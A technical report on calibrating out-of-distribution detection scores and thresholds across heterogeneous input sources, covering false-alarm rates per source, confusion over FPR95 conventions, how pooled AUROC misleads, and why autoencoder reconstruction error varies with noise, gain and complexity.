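# Score calibration and thresholding for out-of-distribution detection across heterogeneous inputs

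## What an out-of-distribution score and its threshold do

Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs that differ from the data used to build a machine-learning model. It is needed because a model returns an answer for any input of the right format. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives the example of a network trained on certain types of skin lesion, which in a clinic may receive a picture of another condition or no lesion at all. The network's own confidence is a poor warning of such inputs. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which assigned its predicted digit a probability of 91%.

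An input is in-distribution (ID) if it resembles the data used to build the model or detector, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. Both terms are relative to that data, so an image of a house number is ID for a network trained on house numbers but OOD for one trained on animals and vehicles. Engineers who monitor machines usually call an OOD input an anomaly, and the two terms mean the same thing below.

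### From input to alarm

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector computes a numerical score $s(x)$ for each input $x$ and flags the input as OOD when $s(x)$ exceeds a fixed threshold $t$.

In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) scored two test images using a network trained to classify CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, dog and ship. One image came from CIFAR-10 and the other from SVHN, a collection of house numbers. For each image, the network produced ten raw outputs, known as logits, one per class. A formula given below combines the logits into one score, the energy, which was −11.19 for the CIFAR-10 photograph and −7.11 for the house number. With a threshold of −9 (an invented figure), the photograph would pass because its score is below the threshold, while the house number would raise an alarm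 because its score is above it. The operator's system might then withhold the prediction for the house number or send the image to a person.

In this report, a higher score means a more unusual input. Many papers, including Liu and colleagues', use the opposite sign in their decision rule, so in-distribution inputs score higher. Multiplying both the score and the threshold by −1 and reversing the inequality converts one form into the other, and the same inputs are flagged.

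### Four families of score

One family of scores measures how badly a network copies its input. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. If $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt copy, the reconstruction error is

$$s(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 .$$

An autoencoder trained only on ordinary inputs should copy them well and copy unfamiliar ones badly. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) judge in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* that this approach works well for product faults and for abnormal regions in brain scans, but suits street scenes less because their layout and lighting vary so much.

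A second family starts from a model of how probable each input is. Such a model assigns a probability density $p(x)$, and the score is the negative log-likelihood:

$$s(x) = -\log p(x) .$$

For text, a language model gives the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) given the ones before it, and the score is the sum or average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. Liu and colleagues call low likelihood a natural sign of an OOD input but warn that densities from deep generative models are unreliable for detecting such inputs. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) found that advanced generative models trained on CIFAR-10 may give images of house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images, whereas the score requires OOD inputs to have a lower likelihood.

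Distance scores compare a new input with stored examples. The comparison usually takes place among features, the numbers in a late layer of a network, rather than among raw pixels. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, rescale each feature vector $z$ to length one and measure how far it lies from $z_{(k)}$, its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the training set:

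$$s(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert .$$

Sun and colleagues used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10. An older alternative, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far the features lie from the centre of each class, adjusted for the spread of the data. It assumes that the features in each class follow a normal distribution. Sun and colleagues tested that assumption on their features and rejected it.

Classifier-output scores need no extra model at all. Let $f_k$ be the logit for class $k$. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that sum to one, $p_k = e^{f_k} / \sum_j e^{f_j}$. Three scores are common:

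$$\text{maximum softmax: } -\max_k p_k \qquad \text{maximum logit: } -\max_k f_k \qquad \text{energy: } -\log \sum_k e^{f_k}$$

The energy formula often includes a scaling constant, the temperature, here set to 1. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but lowers the maximum-logit and energy scores by 5 each. The overall size of the logits carries information about how familiar an input is, and this information is lost in the softmax. In Liu and colleagues' example, the highest softmax probabilities were 1.0 for the photograph and 0.99 for the house number, although the energies were about four units apart. Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed the maximum logit in 2019, also argued that when there are many similar classes, a network may spread its probability over several of them, so that an ordinary image gets a low maximum probability and looks unusual.

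These scores are on different scales. With ten classes, the maximum-softmax score always lies between −1 and −0.1. A summed reconstruction error tends to grow with the number of pixels, and energy has no fixed range. A threshold of −9 is therefore meaningful only for the particular score and network it was set for.

### Setting the threshold so that 95% of ordinary inputs pass

Developers usually choose $t$ so that 95% of ID data pass without an alarm. This requires a calibration set of ID inputs kept out of training. A model tends to fit its training inputs unusually well, so they get low scores, and using them for calibration would make the threshold too low.

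With 1,000 calibration inputs the procedure is short. Compute all 1,000 scores, sort them from lowest to highest, and take the 950th as the threshold. Fifty calibration inputs then score above it (if there are no ties). Two rates describe what the threshold does afterwards:

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \Pr(s(x) > t \mid x \text{ is ID}), \qquad \text{detection rate} = \Pr(s(x) > t \mid x \text{ is OOD}) .$$

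The 95% rule aims at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It needs no OOD examples, which developers seldom have before deployment, but it does not control the share of OOD inputs that go undetected. Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *Adaptive Scoring and Thresholding with Human Feedback for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that this share ranges from 32% to 91% in a standard benchmark with CIFAR-10 as the ID data.

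Humblot-Renaux and colleagues examined ODIN, a detector that refines the maximum softmax. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it missed 4.3% of images from one OOD collection, 11.4% from another and 50.9% of house numbers. The false-alarm rate was the same in all three tests because it depends only on the scores of ID inputs. When they instead tuned the threshold on a separate set of OOD images, the share of missed house numbers fell to 17.0%, but the false-alarm rate rose to 19.6%. Lowering a threshold can reduce misses but never false alarms, which either rise or stay the same.

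*Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (DeVries and Taylor, 2018) suggests tuning the threshold on misclassified ID inputs when no OOD examples are available. For the paper's own score on CIFAR-10, this raised the average of the two error rates by a modest 0.9 to 1.8 percentage points on three networks, compared with tuning on true OOD images. The method requires labelled data and a classifier that makes enough mistakes.

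The 95% figure is arbitrary. A system that receives 10,000 ordinary inputs a day would raise about 500 false alarms a day under the rule, which may be far more than anyone can review. An operator could let 99.9% pass instead, but with 1,000 calibration inputs that threshold would depend on the one or two highest scores, and a different sample could change it substantially. The stated rate also holds only for new inputs that resemble the calibration set. Even then it is an average, so a single threshold can meet the 5% rate overall and exceed it for particular groups of inputs.

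A common summary of a detector avoids thresholds altogether. The AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\big(s(x_{\text{OOD}}) > s(x_{\text{ID}})\big) .$$

Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. Early work relied on this measure. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection", and they adopted AUROC because it "sidesteps the issue of threshold selection". Two years after Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper, DeVries and Taylor remarked that the literature seldom addressed how to choose a threshold. A perfect AUROC guarantees that some threshold separates the two groups in the test data, but an operator still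 has to find it.

### Which mistake counts as a "false positive"

Anyone using numbers from OOD papers needs to know which class is called positive. Much of the literature treats ID inputs as positive, unlike medical testing, where a positive result means the test found the disease. *OpenOOD*, the 2022 paper that introduced the widely used benchmark of the same name, follows this convention. A "false positive" is then an OOD input that the detector accepts as ID, which is a missed anomaly.

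FPR95, also written FPR@95, is the false positive rate when the true positive rate is 95%, and its meaning depends on which inputs count as positive. Liu and colleagues count ID inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs the detector misses when it accepts 95% of ID inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive in their paper on Outlier Exposure, a method that trains detectors on unrelated data as examples of anomalies. Their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that raise an alarm when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. For the maximum softmax on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues report 51.0% and Hendrycks and colleagues report 34.9%. The papers also use different networks and test images, but the two percentages would measure different things even if these were the same.

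Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found papers that use each of the two versions and some that never state their choice. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) notes that papers cite one another while switching between the versions without explanation. Even careful definitions can mislead. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey, defines FPR@95 as the share of OOD inputs accepted as ID but then links it to "false alarms", which are ID inputs rejected as OOD. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a set of medical imaging benchmarks, names OOD as the positive class but measures FPR@95 at the point where 95% of ID data are correctly classified.

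Other papers use different labels for the same quantities. *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017) reports a true negative rate, and *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) reports a false negative rate. The table lists the equivalent terms.

| Label in the paper | Where it occurs | Plain meaning |
|---|---|---|
| FPR95, with ID positive | Liu and colleagues; Sun and colleagues | Share of OOD inputs missed at a 5% false-alarm rate |
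| FPR95, with OOD positive | Hendrycks and colleagues on Outlier Exposure | False-alarm rate at a 95% detection rate |
| TNR at 95% TPR, with ID positive | Lee and colleagues | Detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate |
| FNR@95, with ID positive | *No True State-of-the-Art?* | False-alarm rate at a 95% detection rate |

Hendrycks and Gimpel show that swapping the positive class and reversing the sign of the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged, so the problem does not affect it. For everything else, this report uses "false-alarm rate" and "detection rate" as defined above, and translates "false positive rate" wherever it appears.

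### Sources, and what it means to calibrate them

A source is any known or inferred origin of inputs whose ordinary scores may differ from those of other origins. For example, a factory might use two microphones to detect failing pumps, one of them near a noisy compressor. If the autoencoder reconstructs compressor noise poorly, a healthy pump recorded by that microphone will have a higher reconstruction error than a healthy pump recorded by the other.

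Gutbrod and colleagues took a collection of brain scans and held back every scan of one type that came from a Siemens Vision machine. The classifier's task, telling healthy people from people with Alzheimer's disease, stayed the same; only the scanner changed. They want detectors to distinguish these scans from the original data, because a classifier may be less reliable on them. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), by contrast, describes an evaluation that groups inputs with this sort of change with ordinary ID data, so an alarm on them counts as an error. In a hospital, an alarm is useful before anyone has checked the model on the new machine. Once the hospital has approved the machine and collected ordinary scans from it, those scans belong to the ID data, and alarms on them are false alarms.

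In the third case, a company sells access to a language model and uses negative log-likelihood to watch for unusual requests. One customer sends short English emails and another sends Polish contracts. Their everyday requests may typically score differently, and a request that is routine for one customer could be a sign of a stolen account for the other.

"Calibration" is the usual name for the remedy, but it has several meanings. In most writing on classifiers, a calibrated model is one whose probabilities match frequencies, so about 80% of predictions made with 80% confidence are right. The word can also mean putting scores on a common scale, for instance by subtracting the average score of ordinary inputs from each source and dividing by the spread of those scores, or by replacing a score with its rank among calibration scores (the basis of the conformal p-value). It can also mean choosing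 thresholds that give a stated false-alarm rate. From here on, calibration means only putting scores on a common scale and choosing thresholds.

A classifier can have well-calibrated probabilities and still raise false alarms if its out-of-distribution threshold was set on different inputs. For example, a camera with a scratched lens might take ordinary pictures that are hard to classify. If the classifier assigns its answer a probability of 60% on each of these pictures and is right 60% of the time, its probabilities are perfectly calibrated on them. But with a maximum-softmax threshold set at −0.7 on pictures from clean lenses, every one of these pictures would score −0.6 and raise a false alarm.

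## Checking whether one threshold treats all sources alike

A threshold that passes 95% of all ordinary inputs may still flag 40% of the ordinary inputs from one source. To check for this, an operator needs to count the alarms on ordinary inputs from each source separately. The rest of the audit is putting error margins on those counts and working out what would happen if the mix of traffic changed.

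A hypothetical detector monitors three sources, A, B and C. Ordinary scores are normally distributed in each source, with means of 1.0, 1.4 and 0.5 and standard deviations of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, respectively. A sends 80% of the traffic, and B and C send 10% each. A pooled threshold of 1.45 lets 95% of this traffic pass.

### The audit step by step

The operator first collects ordinary inputs from every source, excluding any used to train the model or set the threshold. Reusing the calibration set would give an overall false-alarm rate of 5% simply because the threshold was chosen to produce that rate on those inputs. Someone should also check the highest-scoring inputs for faults, because any left in the sample would count as false alarms.

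Next, the operator applies the pooled threshold and works out the false-alarm rate of each source. With unlimited data, the example would give these figures:

| Source | Share of traffic | Ordinary scores (mean, standard deviation) | False-alarm rate at 1.45 | Threshold that would give 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 1.0, 0.2 | 1.2% | 1.33 |
| B | 10% | 1.4, 0.2 | 40.1% | 1.73 |
| C | 10% | 0.5, 0.1 | almost 0 | 0.66 |
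| All | 100% | | 5.0% | 1.45 |

B's problem is obvious, but C's is easy to overlook because a source without false alarms seems fine. An input from C that scores 1.0 passes even though it lies five standard deviations above C's mean, and it would have to lie 9.5 above to raise an alarm. A false-alarm rate far below the target is therefore as much a sign of trouble as one far above it.

Each rate needs a confidence interval. If 5 of 100 ordinary inputs raise an alarm, the observed rate is 5%, but the 95% exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval runs from roughly 1.6% to 11.3%. If the true rate were 1.6%, five or more alarms in 100 would occur about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 11.3%, five or fewer would be equally rare. With 50 alarms in 1,000 inputs, the interval narrows to about 3.7% to 6.5%.

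In the example, 100 inputs per source might produce 1 alarm in A, 40 in B and none in C. The intervals would be about 0.03% to 5.4% for A, 30% to 50% for B and 0 to 3.6% for C. These intervals would show that B is far above the target and C is below it, but A could still be close to 5%.

These intervals assume independent inputs. A hundred clips cut from one recording of a pump carry much less information than clips from a hundred recordings. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) compare disease classifiers across patient groups. Many patients have several images, so they resample patients, each with all of their images. An operator can likewise draw whole recordings at random with replacement, recompute the false-alarm rate, repeat this a thousand times and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

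With many sources, some will look bad by chance. If 20 sources each had a true rate of 5% and supplied 100 inputs, the lowest observed rate would typically be about 1% and the highest about 9%. Lotfinia and colleagues compare the gap between groups with the gap expected by chance, and correct for the number of models they test. They also compare groups within each hospital. Of the 1,407 Asian patients in their chest X-ray test data, 1,082 came from one of the two hospitals that recorded race, so a gap between race groups in the combined data could actually be a gap between hospitals.

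It also helps to compare the thresholds that each source would need on its own. *Gate AI* (2026), a developer's report on its own detector of attacks on language models, describes finding the threshold that gives the target false-alarm rate on each source alone, then comparing it with the global threshold. If the thresholds cluster tightly, one threshold transfers well. In the report's example, they range from 0.66 to 1.73, a very wide spread given that no source has a standard deviation above 0.2.

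Thresholds can vary just as widely across real datasets. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers that flag malicious prompts, reports best thresholds from 0.01 on two datasets to 0.73 on another. A "best" threshold usually depends on the malicious prompts as well as the harmless ones, so these figures don't isolate differences in false alarms.

### When the traffic mix changes

The overall false-alarm rate is an average of the rates in the sources, weighted by their shares of ordinary traffic. If source $k$ has share $\pi_k$ and false-alarm rate $r_k$, then

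$$\text{overall false-alarm rate} = \sum_k \pi_k r_k .$$

For the example, this gives 0.8 × 1.2% + 0.1 × 40.1% + 0.1 × 0% ≈ 5.0%. If B grows to 30% of the traffic and A shrinks to 60%, the overall rate rises to 12.8%. Out of 10,000 ordinary inputs a day, false alarms increase from about 500 to about 1,275, although the detector and the scores within each source have not changed. An operator who watches only the total could mistake the increase for a wave of anomalies. If B disappeared and A took over its share, the rate would drop to 1.1%.

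The last step of the audit is therefore to repeat this sum for other plausible mixes, such as those during a night shift or after a large customer arrives, which requires no new data. The overall rate lies between the lowest and highest source rates, so a change of mix can move it by no more than the gap between them. If every source had a rate of 5%, the overall rate would be 5% for any mix.

Raising the pooled threshold does not spread false alarms more evenly across sources. In the example, a threshold of 1.66 would cut the overall rate to 1.0% but raise B's share of the false alarms from 80% to 96%. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) derives the general pattern for systems that apply one alert threshold to groups with different ordinary levels. In its illustration, each group's share of false alerts roughly matched its share of the population at a low threshold.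 At a high threshold, a group with 2% of the population accounted for 17% of the false alerts, while another with 4.6% accounted for almost none.

### The class-wise thresholding study

Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration of the problem in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, using classes as the sources. On seven trained image classifiers, they compared a single threshold with a separate threshold for each predicted class, which is available for every input, including OOD ones. They set both kinds of threshold with the target of passing 95% of ID images.

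The table gives their results for the maximum-logit score on four of the classifiers, converted to false-alarm rates. The last two columns show the average share of OOD images each scheme missed.

| ID data | Classes | False-alarm rates across classes, one threshold | The same, class-wise thresholds | OOD missed, one threshold | OOD missed, class-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (WideResNet) | 10 | 2.5% to 8.8% | 5.0% to 5.1% | 39% | 42% |
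| German traffic signs | 43 | 0 to 24.1% | 5.0% to 6.7% | 33% | 35% |
| CIFAR-100 (WideResNet) | 100 | 0 to 16.2% | 5.0% to 6.1% | 73% | 71% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0 to 27.1% | 5.1% to 10.0% | 57% | 65% |

Other scores did worse. A single threshold on the score from a one-class support vector machine, a model that draws a boundary around ordinary data, rejected 99.2% of the ordinary images in one traffic-sign class.

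On CIFAR-10, the class-wise rates in the table vary between classes with a standard deviation of only 0.03 percentage points. With 1,000 fresh images per class, chance alone would produce about 0.7 points. Guarrera and colleagues probably measured these rates on the same images they used to set the thresholds, so the table shows the rates that the class-wise thresholds were set to produce, but not how closely the rates on new data would match them.

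Guarrera and colleagues also simulated label shift, in which the shares of the classes change but the images within each class do not. For many thousands of random pairs of class mixes, they set one threshold on the first mix and measured the false-alarm rate on the second. The rates scattered more widely around 5% the more the two mixes differed. In the CIFAR-10 case the deviation was only about one percentage point, which is unsurprising given that no class had a rate above 8.8%. Class-wise thresholds kept the rate close to 5% even when they multiplied the number of images in each class by random factors between 1 and 10. They also point out that an attacker could exploit a single threshold by sending many ordinary inputs from a class that often raises false alarms, until the operator makes the detector less sensitive.

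The effect on missed detections varied. An OOD image has no true class, so it gets the threshold of the class the network predicts, which may be lenient. When the CIFAR-10 network received house numbers, class-wise thresholds raised the share it missed from 35% to 41%. On CIFAR-100 they slightly reduced the average share of misses. Guarrera and colleagues conclude from a close look at the CIFAR-10 results that the trade-off is slight and well worth making. The eight extra points on ImageNet are harder to dismiss. They acknowledge that a meaningful threshold can't be set for a class with very few images, and adding classes leaves less data for each.

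### What later studies add

Later studies found the same pattern in groups other than image classes. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, study systems that draw a box around each object in an image and name it. They group the boxes by size and by whether they touch the edge of the image. With one threshold set to give 5% false alarms, the actual rate ranged across groups from 0.05% to 20.1% on PASCAL-VOC, which contains everyday photographs, and from 0 to 36.6% on BDD100K, which contains driving scenes. Comparing each box only with ordinary boxes in its own group narrowed the range to 0.8% to 7.4% on PASCAL-VOC and 2.6% to 5.3% on BDD100K. The comparison boxes came from training images and the test boxes from separate validation images, so these ranges are better evidence of performance on new data than the class-wise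 rates of 2021.

Group-specific comparison also improved detection here, reducing the share of OOD objects missed on PASCAL-VOC from 80.2% to 41.1% at a 5% false-alarm rate. Lee, Park and Kang explain this with a simple example. Ordinary small boxes have a mean score of 10 and ordinary large boxes 0, all with a standard deviation of 1, and OOD boxes of each size score 2 higher. A single threshold of about 11.3 catches none of the large OOD boxes, which score around 2. A separate threshold for each size would catch small and large OOD boxes equally often.

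The choice of groups made a large difference. When Lee, Park and Kang grouped the driving-scene boxes by size alone, one group still had a false-alarm rate of 36.2%. An audit that groups inputs by the wrong property can therefore show acceptable rates and miss the inputs on which the threshold performs poorly.

In *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026), the groups are types of tissue on microscope slides. A pooled threshold that accepted 99% of all ID scores rejected almost no healthy tissue, but it wrongly rejected a significant fraction of the known kinds of abnormal tissue, which were in the training data and count as ID. The paper sets a separate threshold for each predicted tissue class.

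### Why pooled AUROC can mislead

An AUROC over all sources together can be badly wrong in either direction. Suppose every anomaly in the three-source example comes from B and scores just like B's ordinary inputs. The detector cannot tell the two apart, so the AUROC within B is 0.5. But an anomaly from B outscores a random ordinary input from A 92% of the time, and one from C practically always. Weighting by traffic share gives

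$$\text{pooled AUROC} \approx 0.8 \times 0.92 + 0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 1.0 \approx 0.89 .$$

The pooled detection rate doesn't show whether the threshold treats all sources alike either. At the threshold of 1.45, the detector catches 40% of the anomalies with an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, but it also flags 40% of B's ordinary inputs.

Suppose the anomalies come from C instead, and their scores have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. They score so far above C's ordinary inputs that the AUROC within C is over 0.999. But the pooled AUROC is 0.50, no better than guessing, because the anomalies score about as high as ordinary inputs from A.

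*Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* (Inácio de Carvalho and Rodríguez-Álvarez, 2018) gives examples of a diagnostic test whose ordinary values differ between patients. Pooling the patients made the test look too good when disease was more common among those with high ordinary values, and too poor when it was more common among those with low ones. If disease is equally common throughout, pooling usually understates the test's accuracy. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) treats such reversals as examples of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data vanishes or reverses within the groups. In its synthetic map, a coordinate predicts the location of points with an AUROC of 0.73 overall, but only 0.47 and 0.50 within the two halves.

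Song and Lee (2026), in *Look Inside Each Video*, split the pooled AUROC exactly. They study detectors that score every frame of a video, so each video acts as a source. Each pair of an anomalous and a normal input comes either from one source or from two different ones. If $w$ is the share of pairs from the same source, then

$$\text{pooled AUROC} = w \cdot \text{within-source AUROC} + (1 - w) \cdot \text{cross-source AUROC} .$$

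When all anomalies in the three-source example come from B, $w$ is 0.1, B's share of ordinary traffic. Even perfectly separating anomalies from ordinary inputs within B would add only 0.05 to the pooled AUROC, if the comparisons between sources stayed the same.

With many sources, $w$ can become tiny. Song and Lee found that between 0.071% and 0.388% of the pairs in four common video benchmarks came from the same video. They then trained classifiers that give every frame of a video the same score and so cannot locate an anomaly within it. The best of these reached a pooled AUROC of 81.4% to 97.2% across the benchmarks, although the within-video AUROC was 50% by construction. On one benchmark, such a classifier had a pooled AUROC of 97.18%, close to the 97.74% of a real frame-level detector whose within-video AUROC was 82.59%.

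Song and Lee also replaced the frame scores in each video with the video's mean. Across 120 training runs of existing detectors, the median run kept 98.8% of its margin above chance. But for one detector that learns only from normal videos and had a within-video AUROC of 91.58%, the replacement cut the pooled AUROC from 88.59% to 61.92%. A high pooled AUROC can therefore occur with either good or useless ranking within sources, and distinguishing the two requires a separate calculation.

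The effect is just as strong for software that predicts whether an AI agent will fail at a task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) includes a predictor that scores each run only by the difficulty of its task. It reaches a pooled AUROC of 0.945 but exactly 0.5 among runs of the same task. More than 99.93% of the pooled comparisons are between runs with different combinations of model and task.

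Pooled AUROC also changes with the traffic mix. If B grows to 30% of the traffic and A falls to 60%, the pooled AUROC for the undetectable anomalies in B drops from 0.89 to 0.80, although nothing within B has changed. Pooled AUROC also depends on the mix of anomalies. *The Detectability Gap* (2026), a study of detectors for false statements by language models, notes that the overall figure can shift with the proportions of two kinds of error, even when the detector detects each kind about as well as before.

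### Reporting results within sources

The remedy is to compute AUROC separately for each source. *Auditing Frame-Level AUC in Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) does this by keeping all scores fixed and changing only which pairs of frames count: pairs from any two videos, from videos with the same type of anomaly, or from the same video. The calculation requires both ordinary and anomalous inputs from each source. If a source has no known anomalies, an operator can check only its false-alarm rate.

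For a single summary, *Developing Biomarker Combinations in Multicenter Studies via Direct Maximization and Penalization* (2019) recommends assessing a medical test within each centre before averaging over centres. The statisticians Janes and Pepe had proposed such an average in 2009, weighted by each group's share of the diseased patients. In the terms used here,

$$\text{adjusted AUROC} = \sum_k q_k \, \text{AUROC}_k ,$$

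where $q_k$ is the share of anomalies that come from source $k$. *ROCnReg* (2020), which describes software for these calculations, explains the matching curve in practical terms. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it gives the overall detection rate when each group has its own threshold with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The average can conceal a source in which the detector fails. *Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests* (2020) therefore advises reporting separate curves when accuracy differs between groups, and the adjusted curve when only the level of the scores differs.

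A shared threshold can fail even when the detector works well within every source. Suppose that anomalies in A, B and C score, on average, three standard deviations above the mean for ordinary inputs from the same source. The AUROC is then 0.98 in each source. But at the pooled threshold of 1.45, the detector catches 77% of the anomalies in A, over 99% in B and practically none in C, or 72% overall if anomalies arise in proportion to traffic. The separate thresholds in the first table would catch 91% in every source at the same 5% false-alarm rate.

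Lotfinia and colleagues found a similar contrast in hospital data, though they studied disease classifiers rather than OOD detectors. They tested 117 chest X-ray models in each of the two hospitals that recorded race. No model showed a statistically significant difference in AUROC between race groups in either hospital. At the shared threshold, 107 models differed significantly in false-alarm rate between groups in one hospital and 54 did in the other. The median gaps were 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the disease sign in question. The group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the lowest detection rate, as C does in the example. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the threshold for each group before retraining a model.

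### Measures that take the threshold into account

The false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalies is one common measure that penalises poor separation more directly than AUROC does. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, compares the two measures on nine types of anomaly. The same detector scored best on both measures for eight of them. For the ninth, the detector with the lower false-alarm rate also had the lower AUROC.

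Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose the area under the threshold curve, or AUTC, which averages errors over all thresholds. The calculation first rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1. It then takes the false-alarm rate and the share of missed OOD inputs at every threshold $t$ and averages the areas under the two curves:

$$\text{AUTC} = \tfrac{1}{2} \int_0^1 \big[ \Pr(s_{\text{ID}} > t) + \Pr(s_{\text{OOD}} \le t) \big] \, dt = \tfrac{1}{2} \big( 1 + \bar{s}_{\text{ID}} - \bar{s}_{\text{OOD}} \big) .$$

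Here $\bar{s}$ is a mean rescaled score, and the second form follows because the area under each curve depends only on a mean. Lower values are better, 0 is perfect, and 0.5 means that the two groups have the same mean. If a detector gives nearly all ID inputs a rescaled score of about 0.50 and nearly all OOD inputs about 0.51, its AUROC could be close to 1, but its AUTC would be about 0.495. With scores of about 0.1 and 0.9 instead, the AUTC would be about 0.1, and the operator would have far more room for error in choosing a threshold.

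Because AUTC depends on the rescaling, one extreme score can squeeze the other scores together and make a detector look worse. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues designed AUTC with a single global threshold in mind, and pooling distorts it as it distorts AUROC. In the three-source example, if the score scale runs from 0 to 2 and the anomalies again come from B and score like B's ordinary inputs, the pooled AUTC is about 0.40, which suggests some separation, even though the AUTC within B is 0.50.

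## How reconstruction error changes with the source and the normalisation

An autoencoder can give two healthy machines very different reconstruction errors. An ordinary input may have a high error because it is complex, noisy or loud, or because the training data contained few others like it. Preprocessing can remove some of these differences, but it also changes which anomalies the detector can find.

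### Why ordinary inputs have unequal errors

Suppose an ordinary input $x$ consists of a structured part $m$, which the network could learn to copy, and random noise $n$ with an average of zero. If the copy $\hat{x}$ contains none of the noise, the average error is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert m - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert n \rVert^2 .$$

The reconstruction error $\lVert m - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ depends on how complex the source is. A short code can describe the steady hum of a fan almost completely, but it loses much of the detail in a recording of a busy workshop.

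A source's reconstruction error also depends on how much of the training data came from that source, because training minimises the average error over all training inputs. If one microphone supplied 99% of the recordings and another 1%, reducing the first microphone's average error by 0.01 lowers the overall average as much as reducing the second's by 0.99. A small network will therefore mostly fit the common source, though a large one may learn both well.

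The noise sets a floor that no amount of training removes. A real autoencoder does copy a little of it, but the short code has no room for the rest. For example, a linear autoencoder that compresses 1,000 measurements into 20 numbers leaves 98% of the energy of evenly spread noise in the error. (Energy here means the sum of the squared values, and has nothing to do with the energy score computed from logits.)

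In the earlier example of two microphones, suppose the average misfit is 0.3 for both. The noise adds 0.2 for the microphone in the quiet corner and 0.9 for the one near the compressor, so healthy pumps have average errors of 0.5 and 1.2. A threshold of 1.0 would flag a typical healthy recording from the noisy microphone. It would also miss a fault that raises the error at the quiet microphone from 0.5 to 0.9. *IterMask3D* (2025), which describes a detector for brain scans, similarly warns that a detector can classify an anomaly as normal tissue if the anomaly's error is no larger than the errors caused by a change of dataset.

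Scale has the simplest effect. If someone multiplies an input by a gain $g$ and the copy grows in proportion, then

$$\lVert g x - g \hat{x} \rVert^2 = g^2 \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 .$$

Doubling the gain on a pump recording quadruples the squared reconstruction error, although only the volume changes. Halving the gain divides the error by four, so a fault with an error of 2.0 would drop to 0.5 and go undetected at a threshold of 1.0. The factor of four is exact for a linear autoencoder without bias terms. A nonlinear network trained on quiet recordings may reconstruct loud ones less accurately, which would increase the error further. Noise that enters after the amplifier does not grow with the gain, so the factor can be smaller than four.

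Scale also affects training. If one source has twice the amplitude of another but is otherwise identical, its squared errors contribute four times as much to the average training loss. Fitting the higher-amplitude source therefore reduces the loss more, and the network may reconstruct the lower-amplitude source less accurately relative to its scale.

### Complexity bias in particle physics

Finke, Krämer and colleagues (2021) measured how strongly complexity can affect the reconstruction error in *Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly detection in high energy physics*. They simulated jets, which are sprays of particles produced in collisions, and converted each jet into an image of 40 by 40 pixels. Jets from light quarks or gluons, called QCD jets, concentrate most of their intensity in the centre of the image, while jets from top quarks usually have three prongs.

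An autoencoder trained on 100,000 QCD jets detected top jets with an AUROC of 91.2%. Finke and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on top jets and treated QCD jets as the anomalies. The AUROC fell to 36.5%, which is worse than guessing. This network reconstructed top jets better than the first one had, but it reconstructed the simpler QCD jets even better.

Reconstruction error showed a complexity bias. It rose with the number of non-zero pixels in an image, especially in the network trained on QCD jets. Even among images with equal numbers of such pixels, QCD jets had lower errors on average. The same bias would make a detector overlook any fault that simplifies the signal, such as a stopped motor or a covered camera lens, because the resulting input is very easy to reconstruct.

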